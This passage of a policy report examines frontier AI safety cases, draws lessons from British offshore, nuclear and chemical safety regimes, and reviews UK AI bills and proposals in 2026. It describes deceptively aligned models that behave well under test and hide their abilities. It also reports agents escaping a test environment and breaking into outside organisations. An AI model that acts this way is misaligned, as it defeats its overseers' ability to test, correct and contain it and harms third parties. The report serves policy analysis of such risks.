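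Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same problem in a small fragment of a cyber inability case. The fragment had seven components, and they needed 99.3% confidence in each one to have 95% confidence in the conclusion. They doubted that anyone could reach that level when the evidence includes judgements about the future, and expected a full case to be harder still.

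They also separate the risk stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. The difference matters a lot when the target risk is low. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in its argument that the yearly risk is below one in ten million, and the risk would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The 5% doubt alone contributes a yearly risk of one in 20,000, which is 500 times the target. The developer would gain far more by reducing that doubt than by claiming a lower risk.

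Barrett and colleagues do not have a way to reach such high confidence, but they suggest several improvements, including supporting the same claim with different arguments. If each of two independent arguments would be enough by itself and has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is 4%. Buhl and colleagues make a similar suggestion about alignment. But the benefit disappears if the arguments share a weakness, and a model that hides its abilities could undermine several at once.

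Another proposal changes how the probabilities are estimated. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models so that outsiders could repeat the process and inspect the reasoning. This would make the estimates more consistent, but models trained on similar data could easily make the same mistake. Reviewers may also hesitate to rely on AI models to judge how much to trust an AI safety argument.

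The most practical proposal is to have critics from outside the company search systematically for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument. The developer would rank each one by how likely it is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. Barrett and colleagues found numbers difficult to produce, but thought that estimating them improved the safety case.

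A decision-maker may also rely on a sound argument without understanding why it is sound. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that managers under time pressure may approve documents that AI systems have helped to write and that nobody fully understands. They propose that decision-makers should have to explain the safety case, reason from it, predict what would follow from it, challenge it and revise it, and should record what they still don't understand. They devised tests of these abilities for a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but they had not yet tried the tests on anyone.

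In their exercise, the robotics company needed a safety case for the model behind the coding agent in order to argue that the agent was safe to use. Barrett and colleagues report that developers do not currently make such cases available to customers, which is a practical obstacle for companies that use frontier models. The nearest substitute was Google DeepMind's published argument about scheming.

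### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues would build the argument as safety engineers do, starting with hazards, which are possible sources of harm. Safety engineers try to eliminate each hazard, reduce the risk from those that remain and record who has accepted whatever risk is left. Researchers working on AI safety cases usually start with a catastrophe and ask whether the model could cause it, which Feakins and colleagues think leaves too much undefined. For example, a wrongly specified goal is a known hazard, but they say it is unclear whether it should count only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They also note that none of the AI safety case work they cite had gone through formal peer review.

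The case study covers two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates during training to protect a different goal that it will pursue later. The other is a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safety case's top-level goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. For each event, the developer has to show what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence at every stage.

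In the weapons example, this approach lets a reviewer see why each measure exists and what risk it leaves, which is harder to see in a set of test scores. A model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove the hazard completely. The developer therefore trains the model with human feedback, then adds another technique because the first is imperfect. A named person in the company has to accept the remaining risk.

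The approach works less well for deceptive alignment. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But the experiment measured behaviour in tests, and a deceptively aligned model behaves well when it expects to be tested. Collecting evidence at three stages helps little if the model can mislead the developer at all of them. The case study also draws its evidence from published research on various models, so it shows how to organise an argument, not that any particular model is safe.

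They acknowledge that ordinary risk assessment is hard to apply to extinction. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, even a negligible chance of an unlimited loss appears to be an unlimited risk. They respond with the British principle of reducing risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This does not obviously solve the problem, because no safety measure looks disproportionate when the possible loss is unlimited. A regulator would still have to decide how to value the catastrophe.

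Goemans and colleagues gave a partial answer to this kind of criticism in 2024. They wrote that the wider literature on safety cases offers only a basic method, which may not transfer well to frontier AI. They still drew on that literature, suggesting two established engineering techniques for checking whether a developer had missed any risks. The two groups agree more than the criticism suggests. Robin Bloomfield, whose work on safety cases influenced the AISI template, also co-wrote the 2026 paper on decision-makers' understanding. The engineers explain better how to run the process, but neither group has the missing evidence about highly capable models.

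### What a developer can argue now

The strength of a safety case today depends on the risk, the model and how people get access to it.

| Risk and setting | Best argument available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using a model well below apprentice level | Inability, and fairly convincing | Whether the test tasks resemble real attacks |
| Slow misuse by novices of a capable model behind an API | Safeguards, with a rough estimate of risk | Uncertain inputs, and safeguards that experts can still defeat |
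| Misuse that takes only days or a few requests | Safeguards, without a worked method | The developer may respond too late |
| Misuse of a capable model with published weights | Society's resilience | The developer cannot withdraw the model or keep its safeguards in place |
| Sabotage by a model that lacks the skill to deceive | Inability | The model may be hiding its ability |
| Sabotage by a highly capable model in a sealed setting | Control or alignment, as a sketch | No reliable way to rule out deception in training |
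| Loss of control over a highly capable model in wide use | None that is strong | A few bad actions could be enough |

A developer releasing a leading model to the public would need an argument for nearly every kind of risk in the table, because a strong case on biological misuse does not reduce the danger of sabotage. Goemans and colleagues add that the developer must show that it has missed no major type of risk, and that risks that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. They expect developers to rely on assessments by outside bodies, including governments, for that last step.

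## What has Britain learned from industries where safety cases are compulsory?

Britain requires safety cases in several dangerous industries, and most people who work with them seem to think they help. But there is little hard evidence that they prevent accidents, and the people who prepared one notorious safety case missed the danger that probably destroyed the military aircraft it covered. Safety cases seem to work best where operators understand their hazards and an expert regulator can stop the work. Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions.

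### Offshore oil and gas

On 6 July 1988, a gas leak on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, led to fires and explosions that killed 167 men. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found serious failings in management. According to Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*, he recalled 25 years later that the platform had no procedure for shift handovers and that staff often ignored its system of work permits.

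Cullen's 106 recommendations included requiring every operator to write a safety case and get a regulator to accept it. He also wanted to move enforcement from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work. The first regulations took effect in 1993 and gave existing installations time to comply. By November 1995 HSE had accepted a safety case for every installation in UK waters, according to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*.

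The current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), involve the regulator before the design is final. The operator of a new production platform must first send a design notification, early enough to act on any comments the regulator makes within three months. It must then submit the safety case at least six months before operation begins. The operator has to show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and consequences, and chosen suitable measures to control the risks, and that its management system is adequate.

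The platform may not operate until the regulator has accepted the safety case, and anyone who breaks this rule faces up to two years in prison, a fine or both. The regulator can later order revisions, giving its reasons. If it rejects the operator's new version, it can suspend the safety case, and the platform must then stop operating. The operator can appeal to the Secretary of State but has to obey the decision in the meantime.

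An operator also commits an offence if it fails to follow the safety procedures described in its accepted safety case. It has a defence if following them would have made people less safe and there was no time to revise the safety case. A similar British law for AI developers would make it much harder for them to depart quietly from their own safety frameworks.

The operator needs the regulator's acceptance for any material change and must review the whole safety case at least every five years. The original rules required a new safety case every three years. The government replaced this requirement in 2005 with a single safety case for the installation's whole life, according to HSE's *Post Implementation Review* (2020).

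Operators pay for writing the safety case and for the regulator's assessment. The first regulations cost them an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, including work on the installations themselves, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Later changes were much cheaper. In *Post Implementation Review (PIR)*, Burger (2019) estimated for HSE that operators of 320 installations spent about £43 million updating their safety cases for the 2015 rules, or about £134,000 per installation. The regulator charged them another £2.6 million, or about £8,000 per installation.

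### Nuclear sites and chemical plants

The nuclear industry was the first in Britain to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Operators of nuclear plants need a site licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to it. Condition 14 requires the operator to produce and assess safety cases for every stage from design to decommissioning. Condition 15 requires periodic reviews, which operators normally carry out every ten years, and condition 22 covers changes to existing plant.

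The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets hold points, such as the first loading of nuclear fuel, that an operator may not pass without ONR's formal permission. ONR examines the relevant safety case before each decision. It can also order an operator to shut down a plant, and breaking a licence condition is a criminal offence.

The Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations cover chemical plants and some storage, explosives and nuclear sites. Only sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances have to write a safety report, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case. HSE, or ONR at nuclear sites, examines the report together with an environmental regulator.

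The regulators send the operator their conclusions but do not formally accept the report. The operator of a new site must wait for these conclusions before going ahead, and the regulators must prohibit operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient. An operator that disagrees can take its challenge to more senior officials and then an independent panel, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Making regulation work*. After that, it would typically have to go to court. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) require the operator to review its report at least every five years and revise it where necessary.

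| | Offshore oil and gas | Nuclear | Major chemical hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The operator, or the owner of a drilling rig | The site licensee | The operator of a site in the upper tier |
| Who reviews it | HSE and the energy department, acting jointly | ONR | HSE or ONR, with an environmental regulator |
| Legal effect | No operation without acceptance | No passing a hold point without permission | No formal acceptance, but regulators must stop a seriously deficient site |
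| When the writer must review it | At least every five years | Normally every ten years | At least every five years |
| Who pays | The operator, including the regulator's charges | The licensee, including the regulator's charges | The operator, including the regulators' charges |

COMAH shows that a regulator can have the power to stop dangerous work without approving every document. The drawback is that the regulator must act only once it finds serious deficiencies, whereas an offshore operator cannot start until it has persuaded the regulator.

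### "As low as reasonably practicable"

All three regimes rest on the principle that operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". COMAH requires operators to take "all necessary measures", which HSE interprets in the same way. The principle goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner who died when part of a coal mine collapsed. An operator may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

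Suppose a platform has 25 years left to run, and a fire wall would cut the yearly chance of a fire that kills 20 people from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. The wall would save an average of 0.4 lives (20 × 0.0008 × 25). If the operator values a life at £2 million, the benefit is £800,000. A £2 million wall would cost two and a half times the benefit, which is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the operator should expect to build it. If it cost £50 million, the operator could reasonably refuse to build it.

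No fixed ratio of cost to safety benefit determines whether a measure is reasonably practicable, and regulators expect operators to do more when the risk is high. HSE also treats a worker's risk of death as intolerable if it is above about one in 1,000 a year, except in unusual circumstances. If an operator is prosecuted for doing too little, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires it to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

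Parliament could therefore require AI safety cases without first agreeing on a figure such as the one in ten million in GovAI's sketch. But the fire wall calculation still needs estimates of how often fires happen and how many people they kill. Regulators usually avoid much of this arithmetic by asking whether the operator has followed established good practice. For frontier AI, AISI only began proposing technical best practice in October 2026.

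### The loss of a Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined the causes for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and ignited on a very hot pipe. For decades, the aircraft's design had put fuel dangerously close to that pipe.

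BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the accident. Preparing it was the best opportunity to discover the danger, but the people involved treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for more than 30 years was safe. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The Ministry's project team gave too much of the job to a junior employee and approved the result. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

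BAE Systems wrote the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, the Ministry of Defence was the customer, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. That is more scrutiny than most AI safety cases would receive today, but none of the three tried hard to find reasons to ground the aircraft. QinetiQ was independent of BAE, but it depended on the Ministry for business and wanted to keep its customer happy.

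Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, with organisations writing them mainly for themselves instead of paying outsiders to produce piles of documents. He also recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about danger instead of trying to prove safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry rejected risk cases, and they criticise AI researchers for proposing them as a supplement to safety cases when they were originally meant as a replacement. Haddon-Cave's institutional advice had more effect. In 2010 the Ministry created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military aircraft more independently of the people who buy and fly them.

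### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

The most direct evidence comes from the 1995 evaluation in which HSE compared operators' own estimates of risk at 13 installations before and after the improvements planned in their safety cases. The expected number of deaths across the 13 fell from four a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%.

The reduction was in calculated deaths, and it counted some improvements that had yet to be made. HSE could include only installations whose safety cases contained enough figures, and there was no comparison group. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, so improvements to the other ten would together save only about half a life a year. HSE thought the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause, since companies had also made changes in response to Piper Alpha, other laws and commercial pressure.

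Aberdeen University researchers tried to separate these influences by interviewing managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the rest named Cullen's report as the main influence. These answers don't separate the two influences very well, because the regulations came from Cullen's report. Managers generally supported safety cases but complained about bureaucracy, and some doubted the value of calculating expected deaths.

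The researchers also collected questionnaires from 1,102 offshore workers, 72% of whom said that compulsory safety cases made them more confident that companies were managing the risks. But more than one in five thought HSE wrote the safety cases, so the workers' confidence is weak evidence that the safety cases were good.

More recent surveys for HSE, which Burger analysed in 2019, were even more favourable. Among those who answered the question, 20 of 21 company respondents, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to manage major accident hazards offshore. However, the samples were small, HSE recruited the companies through trade associations, and everyone who answered worked within the existing system, which the industry had helped to design. Companies also complained in workshops and interviews that safety cases kept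 getting longer and harder to use.

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, an independent panel reviewed Britain's offshore rules and found them robust on the whole. The European Union then used the British system as a model for its own directive. These expert judgements are useful, but they do not measure how many accidents the rules prevent. The rules have not guaranteed steady improvement either. According to its *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025), HSE warned the industry about "stagnating safety performance" in 2018.

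Evidence from other industries does not fill the gap. FABIG's *Impact evaluation of the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 1999* summarises a study for HSE that did not set out to explain why companies performed well or badly. Buhl and colleagues report in their GovAI paper that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. They base the point about evidence on a 2021 paper by Habli and others. Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, so opponents of safety cases are not the only people who make this point.

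Better evidence would be hard to get because disasters are rare. Suppose that, without safety cases, the North Sea would have a disaster like Piper Alpha once every 25 years on average. The chance of avoiding one for the 31 years since November 1995 would still be e^(−31/25), or about 29%, so even a perfect record over that period would be weak evidence that safety cases prevent disasters.

### Leveson's criticism

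Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made one of the best-known criticisms of safety cases in 2011. She argued that they invite confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. The Nimrod safety case fits her argument well, since the people who wrote it started from the belief that the aircraft was safe.

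Defenders reply that this describes a bad safety case. In the hazard-led method that Feakins and colleagues recommend, the document records the dangers engineers found during development and what they did about them. Feakins and colleagues point out that the armed forces keep reassessing equipment until they retire it. They therefore reject some AI researchers' interpretation that the Ministry of Defence's rules allow testing to stop once a developer has made a single compelling case.

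A regulator that looks for faults in a safety case can also counteract the bias of whoever wrote it. By the end of March 1995, HSE had sent offshore operators 13 notes about problems they had to solve before it would accept their safety cases, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. As a result, some operators installed or modified equipment, and others improved the fire protection of escape routes. HSE thought the operators' expectation of this scrutiny might have made at least as much difference as the scrutiny itself.

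These replies are fairly convincing, but they partly support Leveson's point. Much of the safety benefit comes from good hazard analysis and a demanding regulator, and a country could require both without requiring a safety case. One offshore company told HSE that the whole safety management system controlled the hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read". The strongest reason for requiring the document is that it gives the regulator something definite to challenge. If nobody outside the company has the skill or authority to challenge it, Leveson's criticism is much harder to answer.

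### What carries over to frontier AI?

Expert regulation is the condition that Britain could most easily reproduce. AISI already has the technical staff, but it lacks the power to reject a safety case. The regulator could charge developers for its work, as the offshore and nuclear regimes charge companies. Developers would be the natural choice to write the safety cases because they know their own models best, as oil companies know their own platforms.

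An offshore operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident. Offshore operators worry about fires, explosions, loss of control of a well and structural collapse, all of which engineers understand. An AI developer would find it very hard to show the same. Some AI hazards are almost as easy to name, such as a model that helps a criminal break into a company's network, but others, such as a model that deceives its developer, are much less well understood.

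An offshore platform may stand in the same place for decades, so reviewing its safety case every five years is reasonable, but AI models lack a stable design. At the pace AISI has measured, AI's cyber abilities could outgrow a safety case within six months, the notice an offshore operator must give before starting up. The rule about material changes would be more useful, but someone would have to define a material change to a model that can gain abilities through better prompts and tools. Offshore operators can also cover several production installations in a single safety case if the regulator approves in writing, and developers might want the same for closely related models.

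Jurisdiction is a bigger problem. Nobody can pump oil from British waters without putting an installation there, where HSE can inspect it and shut it down, but foreign AI developers can train a model abroad and serve British users from there. British rules can still have influence overseas, since 15 of the 16 oil companies surveyed in the 1990s said the safety case regulations had benefited their foreign operations. But those companies could not avoid the rules by operating from abroad, because the oil they wanted was in British waters.

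Frontier AI also lacks decades of accident data. Offshore engineers can use past leaks and fires to estimate how likely the next one is, even if some managers distrust the results. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that sabotage research or help with biological attacks. Barrell, then in charge of offshore safety at HSE, observed in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that it often takes a major accident to focus attention on weak regulation. AI developers could at least learn more from smaller incidents. Offshore operators must tell the regulator without delay about any major accident or immediate risk of one, while AISI still depends on companies to report incidents voluntarily.

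## Does any British law or bill require AI developers to submit a safety case?

In early December 2026, no British law required AI developers to submit a safety case, and the government had no bill before Parliament that would do so. AISI could test new models only with their developers' agreement. That autumn, two parliamentary committees had called for an AI law. One of them, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wanted something very like a safety case, though it didn't use that term.

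### The bill that Labour promised

Labour won the 2024 general election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans for the coming session of Parliament. By October 2026 it had introduced no legislation on the subject, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026).

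Ministers seem to have intended a very narrow bill. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told a committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT, and had heard that ministers had postponed the consultation until the new year. The witness also complained that the government's plan for AI opportunities had ambitious aims for adoption but little on reducing risk.

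A bill about future models would have suited safety cases fairly well, because most research on safety cases concerns models more capable than those that existed when it was done. But developers have released several generations of models since the manifesto, so some of those future models are now in use.

The delay may be partly because supporters of an AI law disagreed about what it should cover. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer complained about AI systems that reject young job applicants without their knowledge, and about harm to benefit claimants and teachers. Other parliamentarians worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Mandatory safety cases for a few frontier models and rules on recruitment software would each do little about the problem the other addresses. Breese (2026), in *UK wants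 to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

The peer also attacked the arguments that it was too soon to legislate and that a law would hold back progress. The peer said "wait and see" had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action", even though "we know exactly what we need to do". That last claim is more convincing for recruitment software than for frontier models, because nobody can yet write a full safety case for a frontier model.

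Parliament has passed some laws that touch on AI. The last significant one was the Data (Use and Access) Bill, according to Mondaq, a website of legal commentary. The two Houses argued about AI and copyright in the bill's final stages, but it did not regulate AI models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 went a little further by letting ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harm from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used this power by October. The power looks like a poor basis for compulsory safety cases, which would mostly be about other dangers, such as a model that helps with cyberattacks or escapes its developer's control.

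The AI minister said in August 2026 that legislation remained possible. Figueiredo (2026) reported for MLex, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that in September the government was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security.

### Access without a right to it

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then discovered that its own models had compromised three organisations during tests. According to Mondaq (2026), Anthropic's models had reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner.

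The government responded by announcing an "agentic AI incident response capability", a kind of emergency service for incidents involving AI agents. This could limit the damage from an incident, but it would not require developers to show beforehand that their tests are safe to run.

In September the voluntary system failed more directly when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. Mondaq described fears that this was part of a protectionist strategy to keep new models under American control. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models before AISI did, which gave those fears some support.

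Within weeks, by October, AISI was testing the latest models again, although Parliament had not changed the law. But it had missed its chance to examine Mythos 5.1 before release, when its findings would have been most useful. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers to get access to models as a critical gap.

### What MPs and peers have proposed

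Four proposals were before Parliament or the government in autumn 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and the Joint Committee on Human Rights each asked for an AI bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligence. Some members of the House of Lords wanted to amend the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. None of the main demands mentions safety cases by name, but two of the four proposals include something with a similar purpose.

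| Proposal | What it would demand | Relation to a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth* | Safety assessments with independent scrutiny before developers deploy high-risk systems | An equivalent |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* | Due diligence by developers, and prior approval for high-risk activities | A partial equivalent, aimed at human rights |
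| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | No superintelligence, and limits on the resources needed to build it | Neither a safety case nor an equivalent |
| Lords amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Obedience to an emergency order to shut down an AI system or data centre | Neither a safety case nor an equivalent |

### The nearest thing to a safety case

When the business committee opened its inquiry in October, it intended to compare the protections in a law the government was already planning, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with what it heard about companies' safety tests and incident reports, according to UK Parliament. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns told the committee about commercial pressure, and about contracts and financial arrangements that discouraged staff from speaking out.

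Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which asked for a separate AI Safety and Security Bill. Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, so the request did not come only from the opposition.

The committee found ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". Its proposals, as described by the Society for Computers & Law (SCL), contain most of the elements of a safety case. Ministers would set the objective by deciding which risks society should accept. The developer of a designated high-risk system would have to substantiate its safety claims, so it would carry the burden of proof. Independent evaluators would get meaningful access to the system to check those claims. The developer would need a new assessment after any material change in the system's capabilities,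 safeguards or use, much as an offshore operator needs fresh acceptance for a material change to its platform.

These recommendations leave out the argument, so a developer might submit test results without explaining why they were good enough. Parliament could fix this by adding a requirement for a structured argument to the committee's scheme.

The committee wants the new regulator to be separate from AISI, which would supply technical evidence. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services if their risks could not be controlled. As SCL describes them, these powers look closer to those in the COMAH regime for chemical plants than to those in the offshore regime, because the regulator could stop a developer but would not always have to give its acceptance before the developer started.

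The power over training is especially important because a law that applied only to deployment would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried out that attack during a test, before any release. The committee says that safeguards must apply while developers are still building their systems.

The committee does not expect one measure to be enough and suggests combining targeted rules with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A duty to prevent harm could exist without any safety assessment, but a regulator might then learn of a breach only after the harm occurred. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. It is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, who increasingly publish their models' weights, because such models are easy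 to adopt and difficult to control after release.

The committee wants the bill in the next parliamentary session. The current session began in May 2026, and Mondaq does not expect the King's Speech that opens the next one before late 2027. Even if the government accepted the recommendation in full and kept to that timetable, the voluntary system would continue for about another year before a bill appeared.

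### Approval to protect human rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had started work much earlier, in July 2025, and held ten hearings. It was concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when AI harms them. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives examples including systems that profile prisoners, flag workers for disciplinary action and recognise faces in public places. The committee wants an AI bill and a new regulator, with a ban on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others.

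The human rights committee's proposals include prior approval for high-risk activities, the main feature of an acceptance regime. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and for the organisations that deploy their systems. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) says a new body would oversee the entire AI supply chain.

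The committee has good reason to include developers, because it found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. Safety cases put the responsibility on developers for much the same reason.

Even so, approval of this kind could be very different from acceptance of a frontier safety case. A police force that wanted to use facial recognition would have to show that it would not violate people's privacy or discriminate against them, while a frontier developer would have to show, among other things, that its model could not escape human control. One regulator could demand a structured argument from both, but it would need different expertise to judge each. The committee does not mention safety cases in the summary of its report.

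The government had two months to reply, so its answer was due in mid-November. Downing Street's published account of the Prime Minister's evidence on 30 November does not mention a new AI regulator.

### A ban on superintelligence

Sobel also chairs the human rights committee, but his bill deals with a different danger. The non-profit ControlAI drafted the bill, and Sobel presented it on 8 September. It would ban developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence, and let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could help someone build it. It would also commit Britain to seeking an international ban.

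The bill has no obvious place for a safety case, because no argument could get a developer permission to build a superintelligent system. But developers of other models might still need one to show that the ban does not cover them. Under the bill, a system counts as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", as Mondaq quotes the definition. A developer would have to argue that its model lacked this ability, and such an inability argument is hard to prove for a very capable model. In Mondaq's account, the bill does not require developers to make this argument.

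*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that over 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding regulations on the most powerful AI. Supporting that call does not commit anyone to the ban, because binding regulations could take other forms, such as compulsory safety cases.

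The bill was due to have its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November. Private members' bills rarely become law, and according to Mondaq this one was unlikely to get much further without government support. Sobel emphasised that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". The Prime Minister's proposals at the end of November did not include a ban.

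### Emergency powers in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the one relevant bill that the government has promised to pass. According to 10 Downing Street, it toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations must report serious attacks within 24 hours and face larger fines for breaking the rules. None of this requires an AI developer to explain why its model is safe. The 24-hour rule covers attacks on services, so it would also be a poor substitute for the mandatory reporting of AI incidents and near misses that the business committee wants.

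Some peers proposed "kill switch" amendments that would let the Secretary of State, as a last resort, order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The government rejected the idea. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office told BBC News that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere.

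The power could be used to stop an AI system that was attacking a hospital from a British data centre, although the Cabinet Office is right that a British order could not switch off a model running in another country. The more serious problem is that a minister would have to decide quickly, possibly knowing very little about the system. An up-to-date safety case would help by describing the system, its safeguards and the assumptions behind them. But the amendments, as Mondaq describes them, provide only for the emergency, not for preparing a safety case beforehand.

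The government plans its own amendment, which would commit it to reviewing whether the bill's rules should also cover government services. It announced this after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. This amendment, too, concerns the security of potential victims of cyberattacks.

### Burnham's four guardrails

When Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee on 30 November, after receiving AISI's warning letter, he proposed an international agreement in place of a domestic AI law. 10 Downing Street lists the four "guardrails" that he wants countries to accept:

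- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Three of the four (incident reports, independent checks and a power to intervene) overlap with the business committee's recommendations. The committee wants Parliament to impose them on developers by law, while Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree to them in a "Manchester Compact". He hopes to secure the compact at the summit Britain will host on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

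According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit before acting. But most of the domestic measures he announced concerned the government's own organisation and spending. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He asked companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help. Downing Street's account of the announcements includes no AI bill.

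His views may be changing quickly. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he told MPs that he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet" and was now extremely relieved that he had. Two days after the hearing, Barker (2026) predicted in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that 2027 would be a hugely important year for AI regulation and said that Burnham wanted Britain "in the driving seat".

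An international agreement would have a clear advantage over a British law because it could cover the countries where companies develop most frontier models, but it would depend on the American government. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, the Associated Press reported. The business committee wants ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months and to consider a convention or treaty. But it insists that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

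### OpenAI and Anthropic on legislation

Ministers cannot easily claim that the leading companies oppose all binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out what he thought an AI law should contain. IBTimes UK reports that his list covered risk assessments, tests, audits, independent evaluators and ways to control how fast frontier AI advances. Anthropic's safety policy also recommends that third parties eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Together, these ideas come close to a compulsory safety case with outside review.

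Anthropic wants legislation to provide for independent evaluators, but in September it kept a new model from British evaluators. Reported pressure from the White House may explain the decision, and Anthropic could consistently support outside testing while preferring American testers. A British minister would still have reason to ask whether Anthropic's support extended to a British regulator.

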